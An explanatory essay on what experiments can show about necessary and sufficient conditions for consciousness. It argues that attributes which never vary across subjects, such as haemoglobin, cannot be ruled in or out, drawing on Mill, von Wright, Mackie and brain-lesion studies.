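# Necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness: what experiments can show when some attributes never change

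## What do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean when the subject is consciousness?

Researchers who study consciousness look for the physical conditions under which a creature has experiences. The modern form of this research dates from about 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed a search for the brain activity that goes with conscious perception. Researchers often say they have found, or hope to find, an attribute that is "necessary" or "sufficient" for consciousness, two terms borrowed from logic. An attribute here is any feature of a system that could be present or absent, such as a pattern of firing in nerve cells, a cerebral cortex, the ability to speak, or haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

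### Being conscious, and being conscious of something

The usual definition of consciousness, from Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), is that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Nagel meant how things are for the organism itself, not what its experience resembles. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Most bats find their way by echolocation, sending out high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes, and people have no sense that works like that. If there is something it is like for a bat to echolocate, then the bat is conscious, whether or not anybody can imagine the experience.

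Nagel's definition doesn't mention a brain, behaviour or language. This is an advantage here because people disagree about whether consciousness needs any of them. Including a cortex in the definition, for example, would make a cortex necessary by definition.

Being conscious at all differs from being conscious of something in particular, such as a face or a musical note. Chalmers (2000) draws this distinction in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* and places overall states, such as dreaming or ordinary wakefulness, between the two. More recent work uses the terms "levels" and "contents". In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) use "levels" for the difference between being awake and being under anaesthesia, and "contents" for the particular experiences someone has while conscious.

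As Owen and Guta (2019) point out in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, anyone who is conscious of a face is conscious, and nobody needs an experiment to find that out. So whatever consciousness requires, consciously seeing a face requires too. But consciousness doesn't require everything that seeing a face does, since a person listening to music with closed eyes is conscious without seeing one. Anything that guaranteed the experience of a face would also guarantee consciousness, so it would have to include, or bring with it, everything consciousness needs, which a small patch of visual cortex seems unlikely to do.

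### A match, a strike and oxygen

*The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) gives the standard definitions. A is necessary for B if the absence of A guarantees the absence of B, and sufficient for B if the presence of A guarantees the presence of B.

In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) works through the classic example of a fire that starts when someone strikes a match in a room with oxygen. Suppose the match is dry and nothing else in the room could start a fire. There are four cases.

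| Someone strikes the match | The room contains oxygen | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

No fire occurs without both the strike and the oxygen, so each is necessary. Neither is sufficient alone, because each occurs in a case without fire. They are jointly sufficient, meaning that together they guarantee a fire. They are also minimally sufficient, because the guarantee would fail if either were missing. Strike, oxygen and a red carpet are jointly sufficient too, but that set is not minimal, because the strike and the oxygen guarantee a fire without the carpet.

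Oxygen is thus necessary for a fire but not sufficient. If the room also has a faulty electrical socket, striking a match in the presence of oxygen is still sufficient for a fire but no longer necessary, because a short circuit in the presence of oxygen can also start one. Oxygen remains necessary because both combinations include it.

Necessity and sufficiency mirror each other in a way that causes some confusion. If oxygen is necessary for fire, then fire is sufficient for oxygen, because wherever there is a fire, there must be oxygen. But this inference swaps the places of oxygen and fire, so it does not show that oxygen is sufficient for fire.

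In *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness?*, Gamez imagines a brain with only four features, A, B, C and D, and lists all sixteen combinations of them. The brain is conscious whenever it has both A and B, and also whenever it has C, while D makes no difference. So there are two minimally sufficient sets, one containing A and B and the other containing only C. Feature A is neither necessary (C is sufficient without it) nor sufficient (it must be combined with B). But adding A to a brain that has B and lacks C makes it conscious.

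Gamez could read off the answer because the list was complete and the brain was imaginary. Real lists of conditions tend to be incomplete. Swartz discusses a philosophy textbook that listed five conditions for hearing music from a portable cassette player, including good batteries, working controls and a tape with music on it, and called them jointly sufficient. Swartz's students kept finding more. The listener must not be deaf, must be wearing the earphones or sitting close to them, and must not die between pressing the button and the first note. Swartz saw no practical limit to the additions. With other subjects, the difficulty is finding necessary conditions. Anyone can name several things that are sufficient for a person's death, such as decapitation, but almost everybody dies without them.

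People rarely mention the oxygen when they explain a fire, even though the table treats it exactly like the strike. Pearl accounts for this with a quantity called the probability of sufficiency. Take situations in which neither the event X nor the outcome Y has occurred, and ask how likely Y would be if X did occur:

PS = P[Y(X = 1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0]

Here Y(X = 1) is the value Y would have if X occurred. In a room with no strike and no fire, striking a match produces a fire if there is oxygen, so the strike's score is roughly the probability of oxygen, which is close to one. In a room with no oxygen and no fire, adding oxygen produces a fire only if someone is striking a match, so oxygen's score is roughly the probability of a strike, which is tiny. If 999 rooms in 1,000 have oxygen, someone strikes a match in one room in 1,000, and the two are independent, the scores are 0.999 for the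 strike and 0.001 for oxygen.

Striking the match looks like the cause of the flame because oxygen is everywhere. On the Moon, the same match would not light. The philosopher J. L. Mackie used the term "causal field" for the circumstances that people hold fixed in this way and so leave out of the list of causes. *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) quotes his description of it as "a background against which the causing goes on". An attribute that has the same value in every case under comparison is a background attribute. Leaving it out of the explanation is usually harmless, but it is still a condition if the outcome depends on it.

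### Over which cases, and guaranteed by what

A strike is sufficient for fire if fire follows it in every case within some range, so one fire cannot establish sufficiency. Chalmers makes the same point about the brain, writing that there is "no such thing as a single-case correlation". Whether a condition is sufficient also depends on which cases the range includes. Striking a dry match is sufficient for a flame across ordinary kitchens, because they all contain air, but it stops being sufficient if the range also includes sealed chambers full of nitrogen, even though the match is the same. Necessity depends on the range in the same way, as the faulty socket showed. In Gamez's imaginary brain, A is necessary for consciousness across all the cases that lack C, but not across the full sixteen. A claim that some brain activity "is sufficient for consciousness" is therefore incomplete unless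 it specifies the range of cases, and Chalmers argues that for neuroscience these should be cases in which much of the brain works normally.

The word "guarantees" also needs clarifying. Owen and Guta distinguish several kinds of guarantee. Being a bachelor is logically sufficient for being unmarried, since a married bachelor is a contradiction. A temperature of zero degrees Celsius is physically sufficient for water to freeze, since water that stayed liquid at that temperature would violate the laws of nature, though the idea involves no contradiction. Owen and Guta count biological laws among the physical ones. They also discuss a sufficiency that comes from the natures of things, which some philosophers don't consider a separate kind. The match is an example of physical sufficiency, because nobody could deduce a flame from the meanings of "strike" and "oxygen".

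Philosophers have long argued about zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience. If the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction, then no physical state is logically sufficient for consciousness. Chalmers thinks it is arguable that zombies are logically possible, but he also thinks the laws of nature almost certainly rule them out, so that any being with a given person's exact brain state would have the same kind of experience. Neuroscientists need only the second claim, because when they call a brain state necessary or sufficient for consciousness, they mean under the laws of nature.

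Owen and Guta also give a more practical argument. If brain states were logically sufficient for experiences, a researcher who knew someone's brain state could in principle deduce the experience without asking. In practice, researchers do ask. Someone who denies that zombies are possible might answer that the deduction exists but nobody has found it yet. That person can still accept claims of natural sufficiency, because anything logically sufficient is also naturally sufficient.

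Showing that a brain state is necessary or sufficient for consciousness does not establish how the two are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) notes that destroying a brain state may abolish an experience whether the state causes the experience or is identical to it.

### How experimenters tell whether someone is conscious

Consciousness is harder to observe than a fire, because only the subject has the experience. There is no "consciousness-meter", as *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) puts it, so experimenters rely on reports, such as speech, a button press or some other behaviour that they treat as evidence of what the subject experiences. Gamez observes that researchers do not generally accept a computer's reports as measurements of consciousness, so the work is mostly confined to humans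 and animals much like them.

People can tell two stimuli apart even when they report feeling no difference. In a late nineteenth-century experiment that Jimenez and colleagues describe, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested themselves. Each felt a light pressure on a finger and then a slightly stronger or weaker one. They rated from 0 to 3 how clearly one seemed more intense, and also had to choose which one it was. Even when they gave a rating of 0, meaning that they felt no difference, they chose correctly well over half the time.

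They may have detected the difference unconsciously, or they may have felt something faint and set a high threshold for reporting it. The psychologist Eriksen later used the second possibility to argue against relying on reports, and many researchers turned to measures of performance instead. Performance measures have the opposite weakness, because they rest on the assumption that a person who can tell two things apart must be conscious of the difference. Neither kind of measure is reliable on its own, and researchers still use both. A common compromise for reports is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which replaces "seen" and "not seen" with four answers: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image, and an absolutely clear image.

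Once researchers have a measure of consciousness, they can use the contrastive method, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, which keeps conditions as similar as possible while consciousness varies. In a typical version, a volunteer watches a screen for a pattern so faint or brief that they notice it on about half the trials. Electrodes or a scanner record brain activity, and after each trial the volunteer presses one of two buttons, "seen" or "not seen". The experimenter sorts the recordings by button press and looks for a difference between the two groups. Since the pattern was the same every time, it cannot explain any difference in brain activity.

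Other researchers compare whole states, such as wakefulness and anaesthesia. *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research* describes the reasoning common to both kinds of study as subtracting brain activity in the unconscious condition from activity in the conscious one (C − U).

Some experiments compare one experience with another. Chalmers describes work by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues, who trained monkeys to press different bars for different images and then showed a different image to each eye. People shown two images this way usually see one for a while and then the other, although nothing on the screen changes, and the monkeys' bar presses also switched back and forth. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, many cells responded to the image that the monkey was apparently not seeing. Further along, in the inferior temporal cortex, almost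 all the relevant cells changed in step with the bar presses. This makes activity in the later area a better candidate for the activity that goes with seeing, but the finding is still a correlation. The Stanford entry explains that an experimenter would test whether the activity is sufficient by producing it and checking whether the experience arises, and whether it is necessary by eliminating it and checking whether the experience disappears.

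Researchers are looking for neural correlates of consciousness. Stockart and colleagues briefly define such a correlate as the minimal set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept. The set has to be minimal because a whole working brain is surely sufficient for seeing a face, and calling the whole brain the correlate would be uninformative. The definition deliberately omits "necessary" because someone might lose the group of neurons they used to see faces and go on seeing them with another group. Owen and Guta want experiments to decide whether that can happen. After some thirty years of searching, researchers still disagree about whether the correlates include the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

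Activity in some part of the visual cortex rises when a volunteer sees the pattern on the screen and stays low when the volunteer misses it. Every volunteer has haemoglobin in their blood on every trial. Can experiments like this show that the activity is sufficient for seeing, or only that it is sufficient in a creature that also has haemoglobin? And is it any easier to show that the activity, or the haemoglobin, is necessary?

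## Why can an attribute that never changes not be ruled out?

In the experiment with the faint pattern, call the activity in the visual cortex A and the haemoglobin B. Suppose the volunteer sees the pattern on every trial where A occurs and on no others, while B is present on every trial. The same reasoning applies to any two attributes, and to being conscious at all as well as to seeing a pattern, so it is simplest to call a subject conscious or unconscious.

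### Two observations and four rules

Two attributes that can each be present or absent make four combinations. The experiment covers two of them. The subject is conscious when A and B are both present, and not conscious when only B is present. Nobody has observed a subject with only A, or with neither. In each of those two cases the subject could be conscious or not, so four different rules about when consciousness occurs fit the results.

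| Consciousness occurs when there is | A and B (observed) | B only (observed) | A only | Neither | Is A sufficient? | Is A necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A and B | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| A exactly when there is B (both or neither) | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| A or no B | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under the rule "A", haemoglobin is irrelevant to consciousness. Under "A and B", the activity brings consciousness only if haemoglobin is present, just as a struck match lights only if there is oxygen. "A or no B" would mean that haemoglobin suppresses consciousness and the activity overcomes the suppression. Under "both or neither", haemoglobin reverses the activity's effect, so the activity would bring consciousness in a creature with haemoglobin and prevent it in one without. All four rules fit the two observations,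 though hardly anyone would believe the last two.

A is sufficient under two of the four rules and necessary under two, so the experiment hasn't established that A is either. More trials with the same kind of volunteer won't help, because they would all fall in the two columns that are already full. To rule B out, somebody would have to observe A without B.

*From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness*, a chapter of Gamez's *Human and Machine Consciousness* (2018), describes what a complete experiment would involve. An experimenter shows a volunteer called Briony a red square while playing a loud tone and giving her an electric shock, a combination gripping enough to produce the same experience every time. The experimenter suspects that one pattern of neural activity is the whole correlate of that experience, but the pattern may go with consciousness only when it is immersed in blood. Testing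 this takes four measurements: the pattern with blood, the pattern without blood, blood without the pattern, and neither. According to Gamez, nobody had tried to show that a pattern of neural activity could be the correlate by itself, or that haemoglobin, electromagnetic waves and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) were not part of it. The two measurements without blood are the hard ones, because Briony has to stay alive and able to report.

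### If taking things away never creates consciousness

Suppose we add the assumption that removing an attribute never makes an unconscious subject conscious. A subject with B but without A is unconscious, so it would remain unconscious if B were also removed. This rules out "both or neither" and "A or no B", because these rules imply that a subject with neither attribute is conscious.

Two rules remain, "A" and "A and B". A is necessary under both, but sufficient only under the first. The rules give different results only when A is present without B, which nobody has observed.

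This is the best argument for the common view that necessity is easier to establish than sufficiency. One removal and one modest assumption were enough to show that A is necessary, but they did not show whether it is sufficient.

Anaesthetics are an obvious exception to the assumption that taking away an attribute never makes an unconscious person conscious, because a patient wakes up when the drug wears off. A researcher can get round this by listing the absence of the drug as the attribute, instead of the drug itself. Taking that attribute away then means giving the drug, which makes nobody conscious. Georg Henrik von Wright defends this kind of relabelling in *A Treatise on Induction and Probability* (1951), on the grounds that in logic the absence of a property is as good a property as its presence. For instance, having a variable temperature is just the absence of having a constant one.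 But relabelling works only if the researcher already knows which attributes suppress consciousness, and it fails for any attribute that helps in some combinations and hinders in others. For haemoglobin the assumption seems safe, because nobody expects removing it to wake an unconscious person.

### Attributes that no tested subject has

So far we have considered only two attributes, A and B. We can now add a third, S, which no subject in the experiment has. S might be a different pattern of activity or a device that nobody has built yet, and it might do the same job as A.

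We still assume that removing an attribute never creates consciousness, and we leave B aside for now. The observed cases are A without S, where the subject is conscious, and neither A nor S, where the subject is unconscious. A subject with both must be conscious, because otherwise removing S would create consciousness. The observations don't settle whether a subject with S but not A would be conscious. The rule is "A" if such a subject would be unconscious, and "A or S" if it would be conscious. A is sufficient under both rules but necessary only under "A", which is the reverse of the haemoglobin case.

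So, given the assumption, attributes that are always present limit claims of sufficiency, and attributes that are always absent limit claims of necessity. Real subjects come with plenty of both. If B is always there and S never is, eight rules about A, B and S satisfy the assumption and fit the observations:

| Consciousness occurs when there is | Is A sufficient? | Is A necessary? |
|---|---|---|
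| A | yes | yes |
| A and B | no | yes |
| A, and either B or S | no | yes |
| A or S | yes | no |
| A, or both B and S | yes | no |
| B, and either A or S | no | no |
| S, or both A and B | no | no |
| any two of A, B and S | no | no |

A is necessary under three rules, sufficient under three, and both under one, so necessity no longer has an advantage. It had one earlier only because the comparison included a constant presence and left out constant absences. This mistake is easy to make because an experimenter is more likely to think of something the subject has, such as blood, than something the subject lacks.

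Researchers who call A necessary may mean only that it is necessary in creatures like the ones they tested, none of which has S. The experiment supports that claim, but it supports equally well the claim that A is sufficient in creatures like these, all of which have B. Neither claim follows for creatures unlike the ones tested.

John Stuart Mill acknowledged the same gap in *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843. For simplicity, he first sets out the methods of experiment on the assumption that each effect has only one cause. This assumption excludes substitutes such as S without testing for them. Mill drops it in a later chapter on the plurality of causes.

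An attribute that no tested subject has can also make A insufficient, if it is a blocker. Suppose K prevents consciousness even when A occurs. The true rule is then "A and no K". Volunteers in a perception experiment are not anaesthetised, so the experiment cannot show whether the activity would still come with seeing under anaesthesia. Mackie's (1965) *Causes and Conditions* includes a blocker of this kind in an example about a house fire. Investigators blame a short circuit, but the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler at the right spot. Relabelling works here too, because the house had the attribute "no sprinkler" all along, so a blocker's absence can itself be treated as an attribute that never changes. The assumption about removal would exclude all blockers, which is one reason not to apply it to every attribute without checking.

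### Counting the rules that still fit

The number of rules grows quickly. With n attributes that are each present or absent, there are 2^n combinations. If m of the attributes never vary, an experimenter can observe at most 2^(n−m) of them, and will usually observe fewer, because real studies seldom produce every mixture of the attributes that do vary. A rule labels every combination either conscious or unconscious. The observations fix the labels on the combinations that somebody has seen, and every unseen combination doubles the number of possibilities. So even when the experimenter observes everything that m constants allow, the number of rules that still fit is

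2^(2^n − 2^(n−m)).

With two attributes, one of them constant, this gives 2^(4−2) = 4 rules, which are the ones in the first table. With three attributes, two of them constant, as with A, B and S, it gives 2^(8−2) = 64 rules, of which eight satisfy the assumption about removal.

Suppose B is constant, as before, while A and a third attribute, V, both vary. V might be a high level of dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. The three attributes have eight possible combinations. The experimenter observes the four that include B and finds that the subject is conscious exactly when A is present, whether or not V is. The experimenter never observes the four combinations without B, so 2^(8−4), or 16, of the 256 possible rules fit the results. A is sufficient for consciousness under four of these 16 rules, necessary under four, and both under one.

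If we assume that removing an attribute never creates consciousness, three of the 16 rules remain: "A", "A and B", and "A, together with either B or V". A is necessary under all three. Under the third rule, V can substitute for haemoglobin, so V matters once haemoglobin is gone, even though it made no difference in the experiment. A researcher therefore can't rule out an attribute just because it made no difference under one set of conditions.

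With ten attributes, one of them constant, half of the 1,024 combinations are unseen and the number of rules that fit has 155 digits. In a closely related count, von Wright finds that k properties yield 2^(2^k) − 2 candidates for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. His count excludes the two trivial rules, on which the outcome always occurs or never does. None of these counts is a probability. Most of the 16 rules are far-fetched, and a reader may have good reasons for dismissing them, but those reasons cannot come from the experiment.

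Social scientists also deal with unseen combinations in qualitative comparative analysis, a method that the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s. A researcher might record which of ten attributes each of twenty countries has and ask which combinations go with a revolution. At least 1,004 of the 1,024 possible combinations will have no country in them. Users of the method call these "logical remainders". For the conservative solution, the researcher uses only the combinations that were observed. For the parsimonious solution, the researcher can assume whatever about the remainders makes the final rule shortest. Given the two observations about A and B, the conservative answer is "A and B" and the parsimonious answer is "A", the same two rules that survived the assumption about removal.

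A neuroscientist who reports that A is sufficient has in effect chosen the parsimonious solution, often without saying so. In a study of countries, many combinations of attributes are empty because there are few countries, and a future revolution might fill one. Adding volunteers to a neuroscience experiment, however, cannot fill the combinations without haemoglobin, because every volunteer has it.

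### A table with half its rows missing

A sixteen-row table in Gamez's chapter shows how the error happens. The example is much like his imaginary brain with the features A, B, C and D, except that it has two conscious states. State c1 occurs exactly when A and B are both present, and c2 occurs exactly when C is present.

In the full table A is present in eight rows, and c1 occurs in only four of those. Anyone who can see all sixteen rows will conclude that A isn't sufficient for c1. Now suppose that B is haemoglobin and that every available subject has it. Deleting the eight rows without B leaves this:

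| A | B | C | D | c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

State c1 now occurs in every row with A and in no row without it. The researcher can correctly dismiss C and D, since each is present in half the rows with c1 and half the rows without. B is present in all eight rows, so it cannot correlate with anything. The researcher will report that the correlate of c1 is A, when it is really A together with B, and cannot detect the mistake from these eight rows. By the formula for four attributes and one constant, 256 rules for c1 fit the eight rows.

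Deleting the eight rows without A gives the opposite result. B then tracks c1 perfectly, so a second researcher, whose subjects all had A but varied in B, would report B as the correlate. The two researchers would disagree even though their data are flawless and the same law holds in both studies. A third, whose subjects all lacked B, would never see c1 and might conclude that A has nothing to do with consciousness.

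c2 depends on C alone, so C tracks c2 perfectly both in the full table and in the eight rows that remain after the deletion. The first researcher would therefore be right about c2 but wrong about c1, based on two correlations that look equally perfect. The argument about constants leaves open whether haemoglobin matters for consciousness, because a study in which haemoglobin never varies would give the same results either way.

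### Constants and confounds

A constant is easily mistaken for a confound, which is an attribute that changes together with the one under study. Mill gives an example that contains both. An experimenter takes a bird from its cage and plunges it into carbon dioxide (Mill calls it carbonic acid gas), and the bird suffocates. Mill thinks that after one or two repetitions the experimenter can be sure that nothing else capable of suffocating the bird happened in between. The experimenter may still doubt whether the effect came from the change itself or from the means of making it.

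Being seized and plunged into a jar is a confound, because it happened along with the change of gas. To test whether it mattered, the experimenter could plunge a second bird into a jar of ordinary air in the same way. If that bird is fine, the rough handling was not to blame. The bird's need for oxygen is a constant, because it was the same in the cage as in the gas. The experimenter can't test whether that need mattered by using the second bird, which also needs oxygen. That test would need an organism that can live without oxygen, as some bacteria do.

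Confounds and constants also cast doubt on different conclusions. If an experimenter has overlooked a confound, A may have had nothing to do with the result. A constant doesn't raise that doubt, because if A was the only thing that changed and consciousness disappeared, then A mattered in that setting, but the experiment doesn't show what else did.

Randomising the order of trials, testing more people and matching the conditions more carefully all help against confounds, but none of them can rule out an attribute that never changes. Careful matching tends to produce more constants, because the experimenter holds as much as possible fixed. Von Wright describes the logic of removing one factor as arguing from "a minimum of variation amid a maximum of constancy". The alternative is to compare conscious subjects who differ in as many ways as possible and look for what they share. This leaves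 fewer constants but protects poorly against confounds, because two very different subjects can differ in many relevant ways at once.

The same attribute can be a constant in one experiment and a confound in another. Haemoglobin is a constant when a healthy volunteer watches a screen. It would be a confound for anyone studying brain activity by comparing healthy people with people who have lost a great deal of blood.

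### From Mill's pumps to Mackie's formula

Mill called the comparison behind removal experiments the method of difference. Suppose an effect follows circumstances A, B and C together, but does not follow B and C without A. Then the cause, Mill wrote, is "either A alone, or A in conjunction with some of the other circumstances". These are the two rules consistent with the assumption about removal. Mill's formal statement of the method also allows both, since under it the circumstance in which the cases differ is the effect, the cause, "or an indispensable part of the cause". Mill's everyday example is a man shot through the heart. He was full of life a moment earlier and nothing else had changed, so we infer that the gunshot killed him. That inference is safe, but it also relies on the constant fact that the man needed his heart to live.

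People often don't realise that something constant has an effect. As Mill points out, they raised water with pumps long before they realised that atmospheric pressure on the open surface of the water pushed it up. Every pump anyone had used stood in the air, so this pressure was always present.

Mill also discusses "permanent causes", which nobody can remove or isolate. If a mountain disturbs the swing of a pendulum, an experimenter can carry the pendulum away and watch the disturbance stop. Nobody in Mill's day could carry it away from the Earth. Every pendulum that has ever swung did so in the presence of the Earth, but also in the presence of the Sun, so why credit the Earth? The method of difference has no answer, because the case without the Earth is missing. (Mill's way round the problem was to vary the amount of a cause that one cannot remove.)

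Mill thought the human mind was an especially bad case for the usual experimental methods. Nature never produces a mind without a body and its enormous number of physical details, so these methods are "almost delusive" when applied to minds. About living things in general, Mill doubted that anyone would find out whether the known organic conditions were all the conditions without building an organised body and seeing whether it lived. That would directly test whether the known conditions are sufficient for life. The same test for consciousness would mean producing the candidate attribute without the attributes that usually accompany it.

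A century later von Wright turned Mill's methods into explicit rules of elimination. An attribute that is absent when an outcome occurs cannot be necessary for it, and an attribute that is present when the outcome does not occur cannot be sufficient. Take a conscious subject with the attributes A, B and C. If there is a sufficient condition among them, it is one of seven candidates: A, B, C, A with B, A with C, B with C, or all three. Now compare an unconscious subject who has B and C but not A. That eliminates B, C, and B with C, because all of them were present without consciousness. The remaining four candidates all contain A, so A is part of whatever was sufficient in the first subject, but the comparison doesn't show whether B or C is also part of it.

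To rule out B as a necessary condition for consciousness, we would need a conscious subject without B, and there is none if every subject has B. But this lack of variation also prevents us from concluding that B is necessary. Von Wright proves that a property everything has is a necessary condition of any property whatever. Among ordinary volunteers, then, haemoglobin is necessary for seeing the pattern and equally necessary for missing it. Similarly, a property that nothing has is sufficient for everything, because no case could contradict it. Von Wright treats both results as trivial and adopts a convention to exclude them. Every conscious person ever tested surely had haemoglobin, but so did the unconscious ones, so the observation doesn't establish that consciousness requires it.

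Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, applies similar reasoning to brain recordings. The data are a list of pairs, each consisting of a brain state and the conscious state that occurred with it. Kleiner proves that a brain state can be sufficient for a conscious state, as far as the data go, if and only if it never appears in the list with a different conscious state. But the list may cover only a small part of what happens, so showing that the brain state is sufficient requires what Kleiner calls full measure. This means that the data include every pairing that could occur between a state of the brain system under study and a conscious state.

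Full measure is a demanding requirement, but meeting it would not settle the question about haemoglobin. The definition Kleiner starts from requires sufficiency only under certain conditions, which he takes to concern which subjects the researchers include. A study that recorded every possible pairing in healthy humans would therefore establish only what is sufficient in healthy humans. Kleiner does not formalise the conditions, though he expects the choice of conditions to make a huge difference to the result.

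Mackie called the selection of subjects the causal field, and an attribute shared by the whole field cannot explain differences within it. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer when he did not have it before. But if the question is why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the field contains only exposed men, and radiation "cannot differentiate one sub-region of it from another". The radiation did the same damage in either case. Mackie regards it as largely arbitrary whether an investigator treats a given feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, but it cannot be both at once. A researcher who tests only people with haemoglobin has made haemoglobin part of the field, even if unintentionally.

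Mackie also offers a formula that covers both kinds of constant. On his account, an ordinary causal claim means that some rule of the form "(A and X) or Y" holds within the field. X stands for whatever else A needs, and Y for every other way of getting the same result. In the house fire, A is the short circuit, X includes the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, and Y includes an overturned oil stove. Mackie calls A an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The claim that A caused the fire means, roughly, that X was present on that occasion and Y was absent. A was then "necessary in the circumstances", a phrase that *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* quotes from his later book. It means that, in those circumstances, there would have been no fire without the short circuit.

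Mackie stresses that people can know such a claim is true without knowing what X or Y is, just as they can know that someone is at the door without knowing who. A clean removal experiment on consciousness supports a claim of this form. Haemoglobin, if it matters, is part of X, and any substitute for the activity is part of Y, but the experiment does not identify what either contains.

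## What does removing a part of the brain establish?

An ideal removal experiment would remove one attribute and leave everything else unchanged. Strokes, tumours and surgery are far less precise, but much of the evidence about which parts of the brain are necessary for consciousness comes from them. The best candidate for a necessary part is a small region of the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord.

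### Coma and the brainstem

In the 1930s the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the brainstems of cats at different levels. After a cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord, the cortex still produced the electrical rhythms of normal sleep and waking. After a higher cut, through the midbrain, the cortex produced slow waves like those of sleep, and the cat was comatose. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) describes how later investigators narrowed the location until moving the cut a few millimetres changed the recording from normal to comatose. Strokes in people implicate the same area. Among patients with brainstem damage, those in a coma were more likely than the others to have damage in one small area of the upper pons, just below the midbrain. According to the paper, a single focal lesion anywhere else in the nervous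 system cannot cause a coma.

There seems to be no single spot in the cortex where damage causes loss of consciousness. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compares 171 people with cortical damage, of whom 16 lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 lost it briefly and 64 never lost it. Loss of consciousness was not associated with damage to any one site, but it was more likely when the damage hit areas whose activity normally falls as activity in the upper brainstem rises. Those areas are widely scattered.

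The brainstem region looks necessary for being awake in the hours or days after an injury, but less so over a longer period. Some animals with a cut midbrain regained wake-like activity in the cortex and a daily rhythm over the following month, although the cut remained. Grady and colleagues note that people who survive a coma-causing stroke in this region follow a similar course. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes an experimental model of such a stroke, in which the brainstem's arousal centres became more strongly linked to several structures beneath the cortex early in the recovery. Whether the region counts as necessary therefore depends on whether we consider only the first few days after the injury or also the following month.

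Researchers have proposed seven chemical messengers as the key to wakefulness, including histamine, serotonin and dopamine, but genetic experiments have not shown that any one of them, or the cells that make it, is necessary on its own. For example, mice with almost no serotonin in their brains spent more time awake than normal mice at room temperature because they could not keep themselves warm, but they slept and woke normally at 33 °C. Silencing one group of dopamine cells cut the time mice spent awake by about a third, which is a large effect but far short of a coma.

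Grady and colleagues consider two explanations. Many cell groups may contribute, so that losing one makes little difference, or a small group that nobody has yet tested may be mainly responsible. They think the sharp boundary found in the cutting experiments favours the second explanation. But a cut severs everything that passes through it, so a set of interchangeable groups within the same few millimetres would produce an equally sharp boundary.

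### Redundant partners

Suppose either of two cell groups, M and N, can keep an animal awake. Removing M from one animal and N from another changes nothing, because each animal still has a working group. An animal without either group would be in a coma, so having at least one of them is necessary for wakefulness, even though neither is necessary by itself. An experimenter who only removes one group at a time may wrongly conclude that neither plays a role in wakefulness.

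To find out whether groups of brain cells can substitute for each other, the experimenter has to remove them together, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten groups allow ten single removals, 45 removals of two groups, and 1,023 removals when every combination is counted. The two halves of the brain may be able to substitute for each other in this way. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* notes that damage to one hemisphere does not typically cause a coma, while extensive damage to both can.

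Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, argues against calling the activity of any particular neurons necessary for an experience. One of his reasons is redundancy, since individual neurons die without people noticing a change in what they see or hear. Another is that patients sometimes regain an experience after damage took it away, as the cats regained their waking rhythms. In both cases something else in the brain can stand in for the missing part, though with redundancy it was already working before the loss, and in recovery it takes over later.

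### Conscious without a cerebellum

A single conscious subject without a given part of the brain proves that the part is not strictly necessary for consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, contains most of the brain's neurons, and a few people are born without one. *Small but Mighty* reports signs of impairment in every well-studied case, including late walking, slurred speech, delayed language and poor results at school, contrary to the popular story that such people are unaffected. But people who walk and talk, however late they started, are conscious by any ordinary test.

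This evidence is limited because, as *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes, small remnants of the cerebellum usually remain, many of those affected die early, and researchers have few living patients to study. The cases show that a person can be conscious without most of a cerebellum, but they do not rule out that the cerebellum contributes to consciousness in people who have one. When the cerebellum fails to develop, other parts of the brain may have taken on its functions from the start.

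After experimenters removed almost all of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, from cats, the cats were awake and moving within one to three days. This was surprising because many researchers thought the brainstem kept the cortex awake through the thalamus. Some stroke patients with "thalamic" damage were in a coma, which had seemed to support that view. But according to Grady and colleagues, the damage in those patients extended into the midbrain and pons, while damage confined to the thalamus did not abolish wakefulness. Damage to the midbrain and pons was already known to cause comas, so it was enough to explain the comas in these patients.

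### Blindsight and the heart

People with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field. Yet some can locate or identify objects there when asked to guess, an ability known as blindsight. This suggests that conscious vision needs the primary visual cortex but much unconscious visual processing does not.

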